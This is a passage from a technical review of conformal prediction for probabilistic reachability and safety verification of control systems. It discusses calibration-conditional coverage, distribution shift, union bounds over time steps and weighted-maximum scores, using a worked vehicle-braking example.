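Geng and colleagues ran their tests on three tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard control problems. A pendulum had to be within a range of angles after 30 steps, a car had to be far enough up a hill after 60, and a cart with a pole had to be within a target range after 20. They divided the starting states into regions and sampled 60 runs in each. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the third-largest of the 60 scores. They first tried one small controller for all starting states, then several that each covered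 some of the starting states (four each for the pendulum and the cart, ten for the car).

To judge the results, they divided the starting states into small cells and called a cell truly safe if ten simulated runs from it all reached the goal. The table gives the share of truly safe cells that each method verified. The last column is a baseline that uses conformal prediction on the same data without a reachability proof.

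| Task | Trajectories, one controller | Trajectories, several | Actions, one controller | Actions, several | Conformal prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 46.6% | 79.4% | 6.0% | 40.5% | 65.6% |
| Mountain car | 72.2% | 72.1% | 10.5% | 26.6% | 46.9% |
| Cartpole | 72.3% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 72.4% | 67.0% |

Trajectory-based inflation verified more of the safe cells than action-based inflation in every comparison. With every method, at least 96% of the cells that passed verification were truly safe, and with action-based inflation more than 99.9% were, which suggests that its tubes were larger than necessary. (The theorems in *Bridging Dimensions* state that the inflated tube contains the whole reachable tube of the image-controlled system with probability 1 − α, a stronger wording than a bound on one new run.)

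Geng and colleagues attribute the low rates of the single-controller, action-based version to its loose bounds. One small network could not match the image-based controller's actions closely enough, and the resulting threshold inflated the sets too much. The trajectories hardly differed, however, and the plotted tubes looked the same with and without the trajectory-based inflation.

### Which approach gives the smaller tube

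Huang and colleagues found the same ordering on a linear system with five state variables. When they replaced the whole-run error with one-step residuals, the final set, reached after only five steps, had 11 times the volume (the median over 1,000 calibration draws). If the growth is even across the five dimensions, the set is about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. At step k, the one-step version contains k error sets, while the whole-run version contains one.

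A per-step computation assumes that every error takes its worst value. How much this overstates the final position error depends on how the real errors behave. If the vehicle's model misjudges the brakes and the speed error stays constant within each run, the final position error is 91 times the one-step error, and both methods give 1.3 m. Suppose instead that the errors are independent, normally distributed noise, just strong enough to give a whole-run threshold of 1.3 m. Most of this noise cancels over a run, but in 5% of runs the largest of the 50 errors exceeds roughly 0.15 m/s. The per-step computation therefore adds 0.15 m/s at every step, which moves the end of the tube by more than 13 m, far past the wall.

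The number of steps should also matter. In Geng and colleagues' experiments with several controllers, the gap between trajectories and actions was 2 percentage points for the 20-step task, 39 for the 30-step task and 45 for the 60-step task. One would expect this if the per-step allowances accumulate, but three systems that differ in many other ways are weak evidence.

Feedback can reverse the comparison. At every step, the controller of Knuth and colleagues chooses an input that, according to the model, leads exactly to the next planned state. Errors therefore don't accumulate, and the system never strays from the plan by more than the per-step bound ε. This requires at least as many control inputs as state variables. In their two-dimensional example, ε was 0.215 and the largest deviation they observed was 0.199. When they executed the same plans without feedback, the largest deviation averaged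 12.84, and a whole-run bound on the model's prediction without feedback would have to be about that large. The engineers could also measure whole-run deviations with feedback, as Geng and colleagues did, but they would have to fix the controller before collecting the calibration runs.

A planner that computes a new route while the robot is moving has no recorded runs of that route, which is a reason to accept the larger tubes that a per-step bound produces. The bound can also vary from state to state. Srinivasan and colleagues use this to steer their plans towards regions where the model is accurate, which keeps the tube narrower than it would be with a single bound for all states.

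## Which random draws the probability refers to

The 95% attached to the vehicle's 9.5 m refers to repetitions of the whole procedure. In each repetition, the engineers would collect 100 new calibration runs, compute a new threshold from them, and then make one more run.

### What varies and what stays fixed

Huang and colleagues describe a run by three things that may be random: its starting state, the inputs the controller applies, and the noise at each step. Together these determine a distribution over whole runs. The n calibration runs and the new run are all independent draws from that distribution.

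Everything else stays fixed. The real vehicle follows the same law of motion in every run, though the engineers don't know that law. They fitted the model before calibrating, so the model and its tube don't vary either. Any random choices the controller makes during a run, such as random inputs the engineers add to explore the system, are part of the draw. But the choice of controller is fixed, so the 95% does not cover a later switch to another one.

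Ordinary reachability analysis needs only a set of initial states and a set of possible disturbances. To state a probabilistic guarantee, Dietrich and colleagues must also place a distribution on each set. For example, the vehicle's box of initial states allows speeds from 2.3 to 2.5 m/s, but it does not determine how often the vehicle starts near 2.5 m/s.

### Where chance enters a deterministic system

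Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, point out that the starting state of a system without noise determines the entire run, so all the randomness comes from how the starting states are drawn. In theory one can choose that distribution freely, but they note that the available data determine it in practice.

If the vehicle is deterministic, its residual is a fixed function of its starting state. The starts that lead to a residual above 1.3 m form a region of the box, and the 5% limits how often a run starts in that region. Suppose the region consists of all speeds above 2.49 m/s. If speeds are uniform between 2.3 and 2.5 m/s, 5% of runs start there. But if an operator starts every run at 2.5 m/s, every run has a residual above 1.3 m.

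Sampling more starts can reveal such a region, but finding all of them takes an enormous number of samples. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* calculates how many samples it takes to recover a deterministic system's reachable set to within a distance r at every point. The result assumes that the set of starts has no thin spikes, that the probability density is above some minimum throughout that set, and that the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L. Under these assumptions, the number of samples grows like (e^(LT)/r)^d for d state variables and a horizon T, and in the worst case no method based on independent samples can avoid this growth. For LT = 1, 95% confidence, and an accuracy of one tenth of the starting set's radius, the paper's lower bound is, by our calculation, about 210 samples for two state variables and about 46 trillion for twelve, the number the quadcopter has.

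### An average over calibration draws, or a guarantee for one

Split conformal prediction gives the marginal guarantee

P(R ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α,

where R is the new run's residual and the probability covers the calibration runs and the new run together. Imagine 1,000 teams who each collect their own 100 runs, set their own threshold and make one new run. On average, about 950 of the new runs stay within their team's threshold.

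The thresholds differ from team to team. One team may collect 100 unusually smooth runs, set q too low, and find that 10% of its later runs exceed it. The marginal guarantee permits this as long as other teams' thresholds cover more than 95% of their later runs. But the vehicle's engineers are a single team and will use the same threshold for every later run. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that a reachable set computed once needs a guarantee for the threshold actually obtained.

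Write C for the realised coverage, the probability that a new run stays within q once the calibration runs are known:

C = P(R ≤ q | calibration runs).

C depends on the calibration runs, so before they are collected it is itself random. The calibration-conditional guarantee is

P(C ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability concerns only the calibration runs. The engineers accept a probability δ of ending up with a threshold that is too low.

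Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that this guarantee follows from the binomial distribution. Suppose the residuals have a continuous distribution, and let r* be the value that a run's residual exceeds with probability exactly α. The engineers don't know r*, but their threshold is too low exactly when q < r*. If q is the (m+1)-th largest calibration residual, this happens exactly when at most m of the calibration residuals exceed r*. Each of the n independent runs exceeds r* with probability α, so

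P(C < 1 − α) = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, m,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n.

The ordinary rule takes the fifth-largest of 100 residuals, so m = 4. With α = 0.05, the sum is 43.6%. So about 436 of the 1,000 teams have thresholds with coverage below 95%, even though the average coverage over all teams is slightly above 95%.

To get the stronger guarantee, the engineers take the largest m for which the sum is at most δ. With δ = 0.05 as well, we calculated the following candidates.

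| Threshold, from 100 runs | Chance that coverage is below 95% |
|---|---|
| Largest residual | 0.6% |
| Second-largest | 3.7% |
| Third-largest | 11.8% |
| Fifth-largest | 43.6% |

They should therefore use the second-largest. If it is 1.6 m, the vehicle's inflated tube ends at 8.2 + 1.6 = 9.8 m, which is 20 cm short of the wall instead of 50 cm.

The same formula gives the minimum number of runs. The largest residual is the safest choice available, and it is too low with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, the chance that no calibration residual exceeds r*. For α = δ = 0.05, the engineers need 59 runs, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, compared with 19 for the marginal guarantee. For α = 0.01 and the same δ, they need 299. With only 100 runs, the largest residual just meets the 99% target on average, but its realised coverage is below 99% in 36.6% of calibration draws.

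### How far the coverage can fall

The binomial sum gives the chance that coverage is too low, but not how far it falls short. Calculating that requires the whole distribution of C. If the residuals are continuous and independent, the coverage of the k-th smallest of n residuals follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by replacing each residual with the fraction of runs that have a smaller residual. These fractions are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the residuals, and the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers is known to have this Beta distribution.

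The fifth-largest of 100 is the 96th smallest, so its coverage follows Beta(96, 5), with mean 96/101, or 95.05%, and standard deviation 2.1 percentage points. Coverage is below about 91.1% in one calibration draw in twenty. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that the distribution's lower tail determines how often an unfavourable calibration sample occurs.

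The engineers could therefore keep the 9.5 m tube and make the weaker claim that, with 95% confidence, at least 91% of later runs stay inside it. Vovk also gives a simpler bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the miscoverage is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For the vehicle this bound is 17.2%, almost twice the 8.9% from the exact calculation, so with 100 runs it is worth computing the binomial sum.

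More calibration runs make the distribution of coverage narrower. With Hashemi and colleagues' 10,000 runs, the standard deviation at a 95% target is about 0.2 percentage points, so it hardly matters which guarantee one quotes. Very strict requirements still take many samples. For a failure probability of one in a billion over the calibration draw, Dietrich and colleagues needed 1,047 samples to keep coverage within five percentage points of 95%, and 72,347 to keep it within half a point.

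Huang and colleagues checked the theory by repeating their calibration 1,000 times and testing every threshold on the same million simulated runs. Coverage fell below 95% in 44.2% of the calibrations when the threshold was the fifth-largest score, and in 3.7% when it was the second-largest. Extending the runs from 5 steps to 50 changed the rate for the second-largest score only slightly, to 3.5%, because each run still supplied a single score.

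In return, the sets are larger. At n = 100, the final set had 27% more volume than with the ordinary threshold, which is about 5% more width in each of the five state variables if the growth is even. The extra volume was 39% at the minimum of 59 runs, 6% at 1,000 and 3% at 5,000.

All these results require independent runs, whereas the marginal guarantee needs only exchangeable ones. Suppose the engineers have an archive of 120 runs, draw 100 at random for calibration, and make their claim about the remaining 20. The marginal guarantee still holds, but in 7.2% of draws, more than 5% of the remaining runs exceed the second-largest calibration residual, almost double the 3.7% for independent runs (our calculation). Any extreme run missing from the calibration set must be among the remaining 20, so when the threshold is low, a larger share of those 20 tends to exceed it. With an archive of 5,000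 runs, the effect would be negligible.

### Fixing the probability first or the set first

Once the engineers have their 1.6 m threshold, its true coverage is a fixed number that they don't know. The 95% confidence describes how often their procedure gives an adequate threshold, not the probability that 1.6 m is adequate.

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, show how easily a coverage guarantee can be mistaken for a bound on the probability of an unsafe run. They score each run 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and calibrate with just two runs. At their chosen level, the method predicts "safe" for the next run unless both calibration runs were unsafe, in which case it predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always correct but useless. If the true probability of an unsafe run is higher than the permitted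 E, only the useless prediction has the required coverage. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees that coverage only with probability E², and the useless prediction occurs at least that often. But it is a mistake to conclude from the prediction "safe" that unsafe runs have probability at most E, with confidence E². Coppola and Mazo found this reasoning in three published methods for certifying autonomous systems.

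For the probability of a fixed event, such as the vehicle reaching the wall, they recommend an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion. If none of 100 independent runs reaches 10 m, the probability of reaching it is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%, with 95% confidence.

Dietrich and colleagues call the conformal guarantee *ex ante*, and the guarantees from the holdout method and scenario optimisation *ex post*. For the ex ante guarantee, the engineers choose 95% before they see the data, and the data determine the distance, 9.8 m. With the holdout method, they choose the set beforehand (here, all positions short of the wall), and the data determine the probability, 2.95%. Scenario optimisation also bounds the true error given the observed data, but for a set fitted to the same data. An engineer cannot make the conformal guarantee ex post by picking its level after counting the violations,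 because the theorem requires a level fixed in advance.

The 2.95% would be a stronger result than the 9.8 m if the engineers cared only about this wall and these starts. But it depends on where in the box the runs tend to start, as does any bound computed without the model.

### Coverage at every starting state

Both the marginal and the calibration-conditional guarantees average over starting states. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions can be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right for more than 95% of older patients. Similarly, the vehicle's bound can fail in every run that starts in the fast corner of the box, if few enough runs start there.

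A stronger guarantee would hold separately at each starting state x:

P(R ≤ q | the new run starts at x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

A 95% guarantee for each individual start would be much closer to the reachability proof, which also covers every start in the box. For a deterministic vehicle and a fixed threshold, it would be just as strong as the proof, because each start has only one outcome, so a chance of success of at least 95% would have to be 100%.

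Vovk proved that no useful method can achieve this for all distributions when the starting states vary continuously, even if the threshold may differ from one start to another. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short argument, which for the vehicle runs as follows:

1. Pick any start in the box, say 0.1 m at 2.4 m/s, and any final position, say 30 m.
2. Imagine a second vehicle that behaves exactly like the real one, except that once in a billion runs it starts at precisely that state and slides to 30 m.
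3. A method that is valid for all distributions must be valid for the second vehicle too. At that start, the bound must therefore allow for 30 m in at least 95% of calibration draws.
4. A hundred calibration runs almost never show any difference between the two vehicles, so the method must allow for 30 m for the real vehicle just as often.
5. The choice of 30 m was arbitrary, so the same holds for any distance.

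The outcome is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the method returns an infinitely large set.

Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement to 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Marginal coverage of 99.5% is enough to guarantee this, because a group with a 10% share that failed more than 5% of the time would by itself push the overall failure rate above 0.5%. For the vehicle, 99.5% coverage would take at least 199 calibration runs and probably a much larger threshold. Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better than this.

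Calibrating each group on its own runs can guarantee coverage in a few groups chosen in advance. Further assumptions can also help, such as a limit on how quickly the error distribution changes with the initial state. Some work assumes the stronger property of coverage at every fixed initial state, as *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) does in a safety theorem.

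### When later runs come from another distribution

The proof about the model holds for any distribution of the vehicle's starting states within the box. The combined claim applies to a run drawn from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters, using their linear system with five state variables.

The calibration runs (condition S0) used random inputs and starting states drawn uniformly from a box. The sets were then tested under three other conditions. In S1, every run started at one of the box's 32 corners. In S2, a feedback controller chose the inputs. In S3, every run started at a corner and had a constant extreme input, chosen to take the system as far as possible from its central trajectory. All the starting states and inputs stayed within the limits used in the reachability computation.

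The table compares sets built from prediction errors with two kinds of directly calibrated sets. One kind is calibrated on the distance from the run to the model's tube, and the other uses no model. The target was 95%.

| Test condition | Error within threshold | Run inside prediction-error sets | Run inside direct sets, with model | Run inside direct sets, no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0: as in calibration | 98.0% | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
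| S1: corner starts | 97.7% | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| S2: feedback controller | 98.1% | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| S3: corner starts, extreme inputs | 97.9% | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

Under S3, the runs stay near the edge of the model's tube, where calibration runs seldom went, and many leave the directly calibrated sets. The prediction-error sets contain the whole tube and fail only if the prediction errors grow. The first column of results shows that these errors hardly changed.

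The slack in the tube cannot explain that first column, because it concerns the errors alone. For a linear system, Huang and colleagues split the prediction error into two sums:

e(k) = Σ Aᵏ⁻¹⁻ⁱ w(i) + Σ Aᵏ⁻¹⁻ⁱ d(i), over i = 0, …, k−1.

Here A is the true system matrix and w(i) is the noise at step i. The model error d(i) is the difference between the true and fitted matrices, applied to the predicted state and input at that step. The noise sum has the same distribution for every initial state and controller. Only the model-error sum depends on the trajectory, and it was small because the system and the fitted model were both linear.

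This makes the test a favourable case. A model with the wrong form can have large errors in regions that the calibration runs rarely visited. A deterministic system has no noise sum, so the whole residual is model error and can change completely when the starting states change.

Huang and colleagues also derive a correction. Suppose the model error never changes a run's score by more than ρ, for any start and input within the limits. Noise alone would then have given a threshold of at most q + ρ. Model error can add at most another ρ to the score of a new run under any distribution, so q + 2ρ is a valid threshold for every choice of starts and controller within the limits. If the vehicle's dynamics are linear with added noise, and the engineers can show that ρ is at most 0.05 m, the threshold rises from 1.6 m to 1.7 m and the tube ends at 9.9 m. With ρ = 0.1 m, the tube reaches the wall.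 ρ is hard to find because it is a worst-case bound on the model's error, and Huang and colleagues leave estimating such a bound from data to future work.

### When the bound itself changes the controller

Engineers often use an error bound to design a controller, which then produces different runs from the ones that gave the bound. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a simple example in which this makes the system unsafe. The system has a single state x, which must not fall below zero. According to the model, a positive input raises x, but in the real system it lowers x. The calibration runs all use a constant negative input, so the real x rises and every run is safe. From these runs, the engineers obtain a threshold r for the model's error.

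They then build a controller that keeps x above zero according to the model, with a safety margin of r. Near x = 0 this controller applies a positive input of roughly r or more, which pushes the real system across the boundary. A larger margin makes the controller push harder in this wrong direction. The threshold was correct for the calibration controller, but that controller's runs contained no positive inputs.

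To remedy this, they change the controller in stages. At each stage, they collect new calibration runs and limit how much the next change can increase the model's error.

### Allowing for a limited shift

Hashemi and colleagues allow the distribution to change without specifying how, as long as the change is small. They calibrate on simulated runs and assume that the distribution of real runs lies within a distance τ of the simulated one. The threshold then has to hold for every distribution within that distance.

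The calculation is simplest when the distance is total variation, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for any one event. If a simulated run stays within q with probability p, a real run does so with probability at least p − τ. Guaranteeing 1 − α for real runs therefore requires calibrating for 1 − α + τ in simulation.

Suppose the vehicle's 100 calibration runs came from a simulator and the engineers want a marginal guarantee of 95%. For a shift of τ = 0.02, they need 97% in simulation, so they use the third-largest residual as the threshold instead of the fifth-largest. For τ = 0.04, they need 99% and must use the largest. For τ = 0.05, they would need 100%, which no finite threshold can guarantee, however many simulated runs they collect. A shift of that size allows one real run in twenty to do something that never happens in the simulator, such as sliding on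 ice, and the engineers cannot use simulated runs to bound how far the vehicle slides. In general, no bound exists when τ is at least α.

The method also works with other measures of distance. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, rules out events that are impossible in the simulator, so a finite threshold always exists given enough runs. But a limit of 0.05 still reduces the permitted miscoverage from 5% to about 0.8% (our calculation).

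The user has to supply τ, and the simulated runs contain no information about it. The total variation distance between Huang and colleagues' corner starts and uniform starts is 1, the maximum, because a uniform draw practically never lands exactly on a corner. If τ measured the shift in whole runs, no bound would therefore be possible for S1 and S3, even though the residuals hardly changed. Hashemi and colleagues note that the shift in the residuals is never larger than the shift in the runs, so bounding the residual shift is enough. But estimating that shift requires residuals from the real vehicle, and engineers who have enough of those can calibrate on them directly.

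## Adding up failures over time steps and state variables

The vehicle's 1.3 m threshold covers all 50 steps together because the engineers reduced each run to its largest error before calibrating. They could instead have calibrated each step separately, sorting the 100 errors at each step to get 50 thresholds. Many methods for predicting trajectories work this way, but the percentage they report has a different meaning.

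### Covered at each step, or covered at every step

Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026), in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, define both kinds of claim for Kalman filters, which estimate a system's state from noisy measurements. For the vehicle, let e(k) be the error at step k and q(k) the threshold for that step. Pointwise coverage means that

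P(|e(k)| ≤ q(k)) ≥ 1 − α for each k = 1, …, K.

Joint coverage means that

P(|e(k)| ≤ q(k) for all k = 1, …, K) ≥ 1 − α.

A safety claim needs joint coverage over all 50 steps, because a vehicle that hits the wall at any step has crashed. With pointwise coverage of 95%, joint coverage can be anywhere from zero to 95%. If failures at different steps are independent, only about 8% of runs stay within the thresholds throughout. If the same runs fail at every step, 95% do. Joint coverage is zero if one twentieth of the runs fail at step 1, a different twentieth at step 2, and so on, since every run has then failed once by step 20.

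*TRACE-CRC* (2026) measured the gap on forecasts of how a radio channel changes, with a target of covering 90% of trajectories. Calibrating each forecast step separately covered 71.0% of them, and an adaptive variant covered 74.4%. Calibrating on the largest error in each trajectory covered 88.2% but gave much wider regions. That is still slightly below the target, but the comparison used one fixed split of the data, and a marginal guarantee holds only on average over calibration draws, so coverage can fall short on any one of them.

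### The union bound and its cost in data

The usual way to turn pointwise coverage into joint coverage is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. With K steps and d state variables there are dK errors. If each one exceeds its threshold with probability at most α/(dK), then

P(at least one error exceeds its threshold) ≤ dK × α/(dK) = α.

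This holds no matter how the errors depend on one another. For the vehicle, with 50 steps and one measured variable, each step can have a failure probability of at most 0.05/50, or 0.1%.

Such small allowances require many calibration runs. A finite marginal threshold at level α needs at least 1/α − 1 runs, so the minimum for the vehicle rises from 19 to 999, or to 3,999 if the engineers also bound three more state variables. The calibration-conditional guarantee needs 59 runs for a single threshold. With 2,995 runs, the engineers can be 95% confident in each of the 50 thresholds taken alone, but to be 95% confident in all 50 at once, they must also divide δ by 50. The table gives the minimum number of runs for α = δ = 0.05 (our calculations).

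| Thresholds | Marginal | Conditional, δ undivided | Conditional, δ divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 59 | 59 |
| 50 (50 steps, one variable) | 999 | about 3,000 | about 6,900 |
| 200 (50 steps, four variables) | 3,999 | about 12,000 | about 33,000 |

The engineers have 100 runs, so this method gives them no finite bound at the 95% level. The best they can do is take the largest of the 100 errors at each step as the bound. A new run exceeds the bound at any given step with probability at most 1/101. Over 50 steps these probabilities add up to at most 49.5%, so the run stays within all 50 bounds with probability at least 50.5%.

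Dividing only δ across time steps does not ensure joint coverage. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) sets a threshold for each of K steps by a statistical test at level δ/K, and keeps the same α at every step. With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is then at most α at each of the K steps, but the probability of a failure at some step can exceed α. The paper notes that corrections tighter than the union bound exist but would require ordering the test results across time steps.

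In 2023, Hashemi and colleagues used the union bound in reachability analysis, with a separate threshold for every state variable at every time step. Their adaptive cruise control example has six variables and 50 steps, which gives 300 errors. A total failure probability of 1% allows each error a 1 in 30,000 chance of exceeding its threshold. They used 40,000 calibration runs, which is enough to make the thresholds finite. They report using the same number of runs for a quadcopter with 12 variables and 600 errors. Finite thresholds at 1% would require 59,999 runs there, so by our calculation the 40,000 runs support a failure probability of 1.5% at best.

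### When the union bound is wasteful

The union bound counts a run once for each step at which it fails, so the bound is exact when no run fails more than once. It is also close when failures are independent. For example, if each of 50 steps has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.88%, and the bound is 5%.

Position errors at different time steps are rarely independent. A vehicle that is 1.5 m ahead of its prediction at step 49 will be about 1.5 m ahead at step 50 too. If the same runs failed at all 50 steps, only 0.1% of runs would fail, and the error bounds would be wider than the engineers needed for their 95% coverage target.

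Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues measured how far the union bound exceeds a 95% coverage target in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023). They used two simulated forecasting tasks, predicting a pedestrian's position over 20 steps and an F-16 fighter jet's altitude over 25 steps. On average over 100 trials, the union bound covered 99.45% of the pedestrian runs and 99.3% of the F-16 runs. It allowed each F-16 step a 0.2% chance of failure. If failures at that rate had been independent across steps, 4.9% of runs would have failed, but only 0.7% did.

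The sets grow more when extreme errors are more common. In a normal distribution, 95% of errors lie within 1.96 standard deviations and 99.9% within 3.29, so the stricter threshold is 1.7 times as large. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often, it is 4.1 times as large. In experiments by Cleaveland and colleagues, avoiding the union bound likewise shrank the regions more for the pedestrians, whose errors had the longer tail, than for the F-16.

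### One score for the whole run

The alternative is to calibrate a single score per run, the largest weighted error R = max w_j |e_j| that Hashemi and colleagues used in their 2024 theorem. It needs no splitting of α, because

R ≤ q if and only if |e_j| ≤ q/w_j for every j = 1, …, dK.

The two sides describe the same event. Split conformal prediction makes the left side hold with probability at least 1 − α, so the right side, which is joint coverage over all steps and variables, does too. There is only one threshold, so α does not have to be divided among the steps and variables. The engineers need 19 runs for a marginal guarantee, or 59 for a calibration-conditional one, whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000. They must choose the weights without using the calibration runs.

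Bounding the maximum of the weighted errors also doesn't require knowing how the errors depend on each other. If the weighted errors at the 50 steps are independent and identically distributed, a 95% threshold for their maximum gives each step a failure probability of 0.103%, almost the same as the union bound's 0.1%. If the errors rise and fall together, the threshold is lower. In experiments by Cleaveland and colleagues, this kind of score covered 95.58% of the pedestrian runs and 95.3% of the F-16 runs, close to the 95% target.

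The union bound is still useful when nobody has recorded whole runs, because the thresholds for different steps can come from different recordings. It also handles errors that the score cannot include. For example, a score based on measured positions cannot include the sensor error that Huang and colleagues consider. They assume that this error exceeds a known limit with probability at most α_v at any one step. Over N steps and the initial state, this lowers coverage by up to (N + 1)α_v.

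### Choosing the weights

The vehicle's residual weights every step equally, so the inflated tube is 1.3 m wider on each side from the first step onwards. This margin is far larger than necessary after a tenth of a second, when the vehicle has moved about 25 cm. Prediction errors usually grow with time, so with equal weights the maximum usually comes from a late step.

Suppose the engineers expect errors to grow in proportion to time and set w_k = 50/k. Their new threshold, which is also the bound at step 50, might be 1.4 m. The bound at step 10 is then only 0.28 m, and the top of the tube there falls from 3.84 m to 2.82 m. This would help if there were a barrier near the start, but it does not help with the wall, because the tube now ends at 9.6 m instead of 9.5 m. No choice of weights can bring the bound at step 50 below the fifth-largest of the 100 errors at that step, and equal weights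 already give a bound close to that value if the error in most runs is largest at the last step.

Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights by optimisation, on runs they set aside for the purpose. They look for weights that add up to 1 and make the (1 − α) quantile of the scores as small as possible. The difficulty is that both the maximum and the quantile are awkward functions to optimise. They proceed in three steps:

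1. They write the maximum as a set of linear constraints, with yes-or-no variables that mark which step has the largest weighted error.
2. They write the quantile as the solution of a linear program, then replace that program by its optimality conditions. Some of these conditions state that, of two nonnegative variables, at least one must be zero. A problem with such conditions is called a linear complementarity program.
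3. They drop the yes-or-no variables, which leaves each score free to be larger than its maximum. They prove that the optimal value stays the same, since raising a score can never lower the quantile.

In one pedestrian trial, the weights fell from 0.211 at the first step to 0.0118 at the twentieth, so the region after 2.5 seconds had about 18 times the radius of the first. The optimisation took a fifth of a second on average, with 50 runs for the weights and 596 for calibration. For the F-16, using 400 runs for the weights instead of 100 gave slightly smaller regions but left fewer runs for calibration, and the coverage varied a little more from trial to trial. The union bound's regions are visibly larger in the paper's plots for both tasks, but the paper doesn't give a ratio.

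In their 2023 paper, Hashemi and colleagues had already conceded that the union bound could be conservative for many variables or long horizons, and had named this method as a possible remedy. In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues adopted the weighted maximum but learned the weights while training the model. Their training loss has two parts. One makes a trainable number q match the required quantile of the scores, and the other is

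q (1/w_1 + 1/w_2 + … + 1/w_dK),

the sum of the half-widths q/w_j of the box that inflates the tube. This is a different goal from Cleaveland and colleagues'. With weights that add up to 1, minimising q is the same as maximising the sum of the reciprocals of the radii, which favours making a few regions very small. Minimising the sum of the half-widths puts more emphasis on the largest ones.

After training, they tighten the weights on a fresh set of runs. For each component j, they use the largest value of |e_j|/R among these runs as the new 1/w_j. This value cannot exceed the old 1/w_j, because w_j |e_j| is at most R by definition, so the box can only shrink. No run's score changes on this data set, so the quantile of the scores doesn't either. A plot for the Van der Pol oscillator shows a tighter tube with this step.

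For the quadcopter with 12 state variables, 100 steps and a 99.99% target, Hashemi and colleagues calculate that their 2023 method would have needed 24 million calibration runs, whereas their new method needs 10,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because the formula in the 2023 paper gives about twice the true minimum. By our calculation, the union bound requires 12 million runs, which is still 1,200 times as many as the new method needs, because there is a separate error to bound for each of the 12 variables at each of the 100 steps.

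In *PCA-DDReach* (2025), Hashemi and colleagues rotated and recentred the errors before taking the maximum. If the errors in two variables are correlated, they form a slanted cloud, and a box aligned with the cloud fits it more closely than an upright box centred on zero. Each weight is one over the largest rotated error in the training runs. On the same quadcopter task, the plotted tube is smaller than the 2024 one, but part of that improvement comes from the paper's smaller networks, for which the verification tool could compute exact reachable sets.

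Huang and colleagues use weights to normalise each error, dividing it by its typical size in the training runs. Without the weights, the final set had 554 times the volume (the median over 1,000 calibration draws). The noise in this experiment was very unequal, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in one of the five state variables and 0.005 in the other four. Without normalisation, the noisy variable sets the threshold, and the other four get an allowance meant for errors 20 times as large as theirs. If all the extra volume comes from those four, the set is about 4.9 times too wide in each of them. Normalisation should matter much less in most of their other experiments, where the noise was equally strong in all five variables. *JEPA-Shield* normalises its scores for the same reason, to keep coordinates or time steps with large numerical scales from dominating the maximum.

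### Why neither method reaches an unbounded horizon

With a finite number of runs, the union bound cannot guarantee that a system stays safe indefinitely. For n runs, a finite threshold at one step requires an allowance of at least 1/(n + 1), and the allowances can add up to at most α. So at most α(n + 1) steps can have a finite threshold, however engineers divide α among them. With 100 runs and α = 0.05, that is five steps, or half a second of driving. A million runs would allow 50,000 steps, or 83 minutes.

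Unequal allowances don't help. Allowances of α/2, α/4, α/8 and so on add up to α over infinitely many steps, but each step requires twice as many runs as the one before. Step 50 alone would require about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs.

With a whole-run score, the number of runs no longer depends on the horizon, but each run has to cover the whole horizon. If the vehicle's brakes start to overheat at step 60, none of the 50-step calibration runs will show it. In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi and colleagues used a 5,000-step horizon for a quadcopter flying to a sequence of goals, with 20,000 calibration runs and a 99.99% target. They bounded the errors at 4,501 of those steps, for which the union bound would have needed about 540 million runs. The guarantee still ends after five seconds of flight, where the recordings end.

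*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* trains a model that predicts one step at a time and can predict over any horizon without retraining. Its error bounds still cover only a fixed number of steps, because they come from the weighted maximum of Cleaveland and colleagues, a score defined over those steps. To verify a longer horizon, the user needs a score that includes the additional steps.

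Engineers could also try to join several 50-step guarantees. The vehicle's second stretch would begin at 0.91 m/s or less and several metres further on, far outside the original box, so it would need its own tube and its own calibration. Each stretch would also add as much as 5% to the failure probability, so the guarantee would fall to zero after 20 stretches, or 100 seconds. The method of Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues has the same problem with single steps. In their experiment, the sets they propagated from a single one-step threshold were substantially smaller than those from a maximum over the run, but their guarantee of 1 − kα over k steps reaches zero at step 20 for α = 5%.

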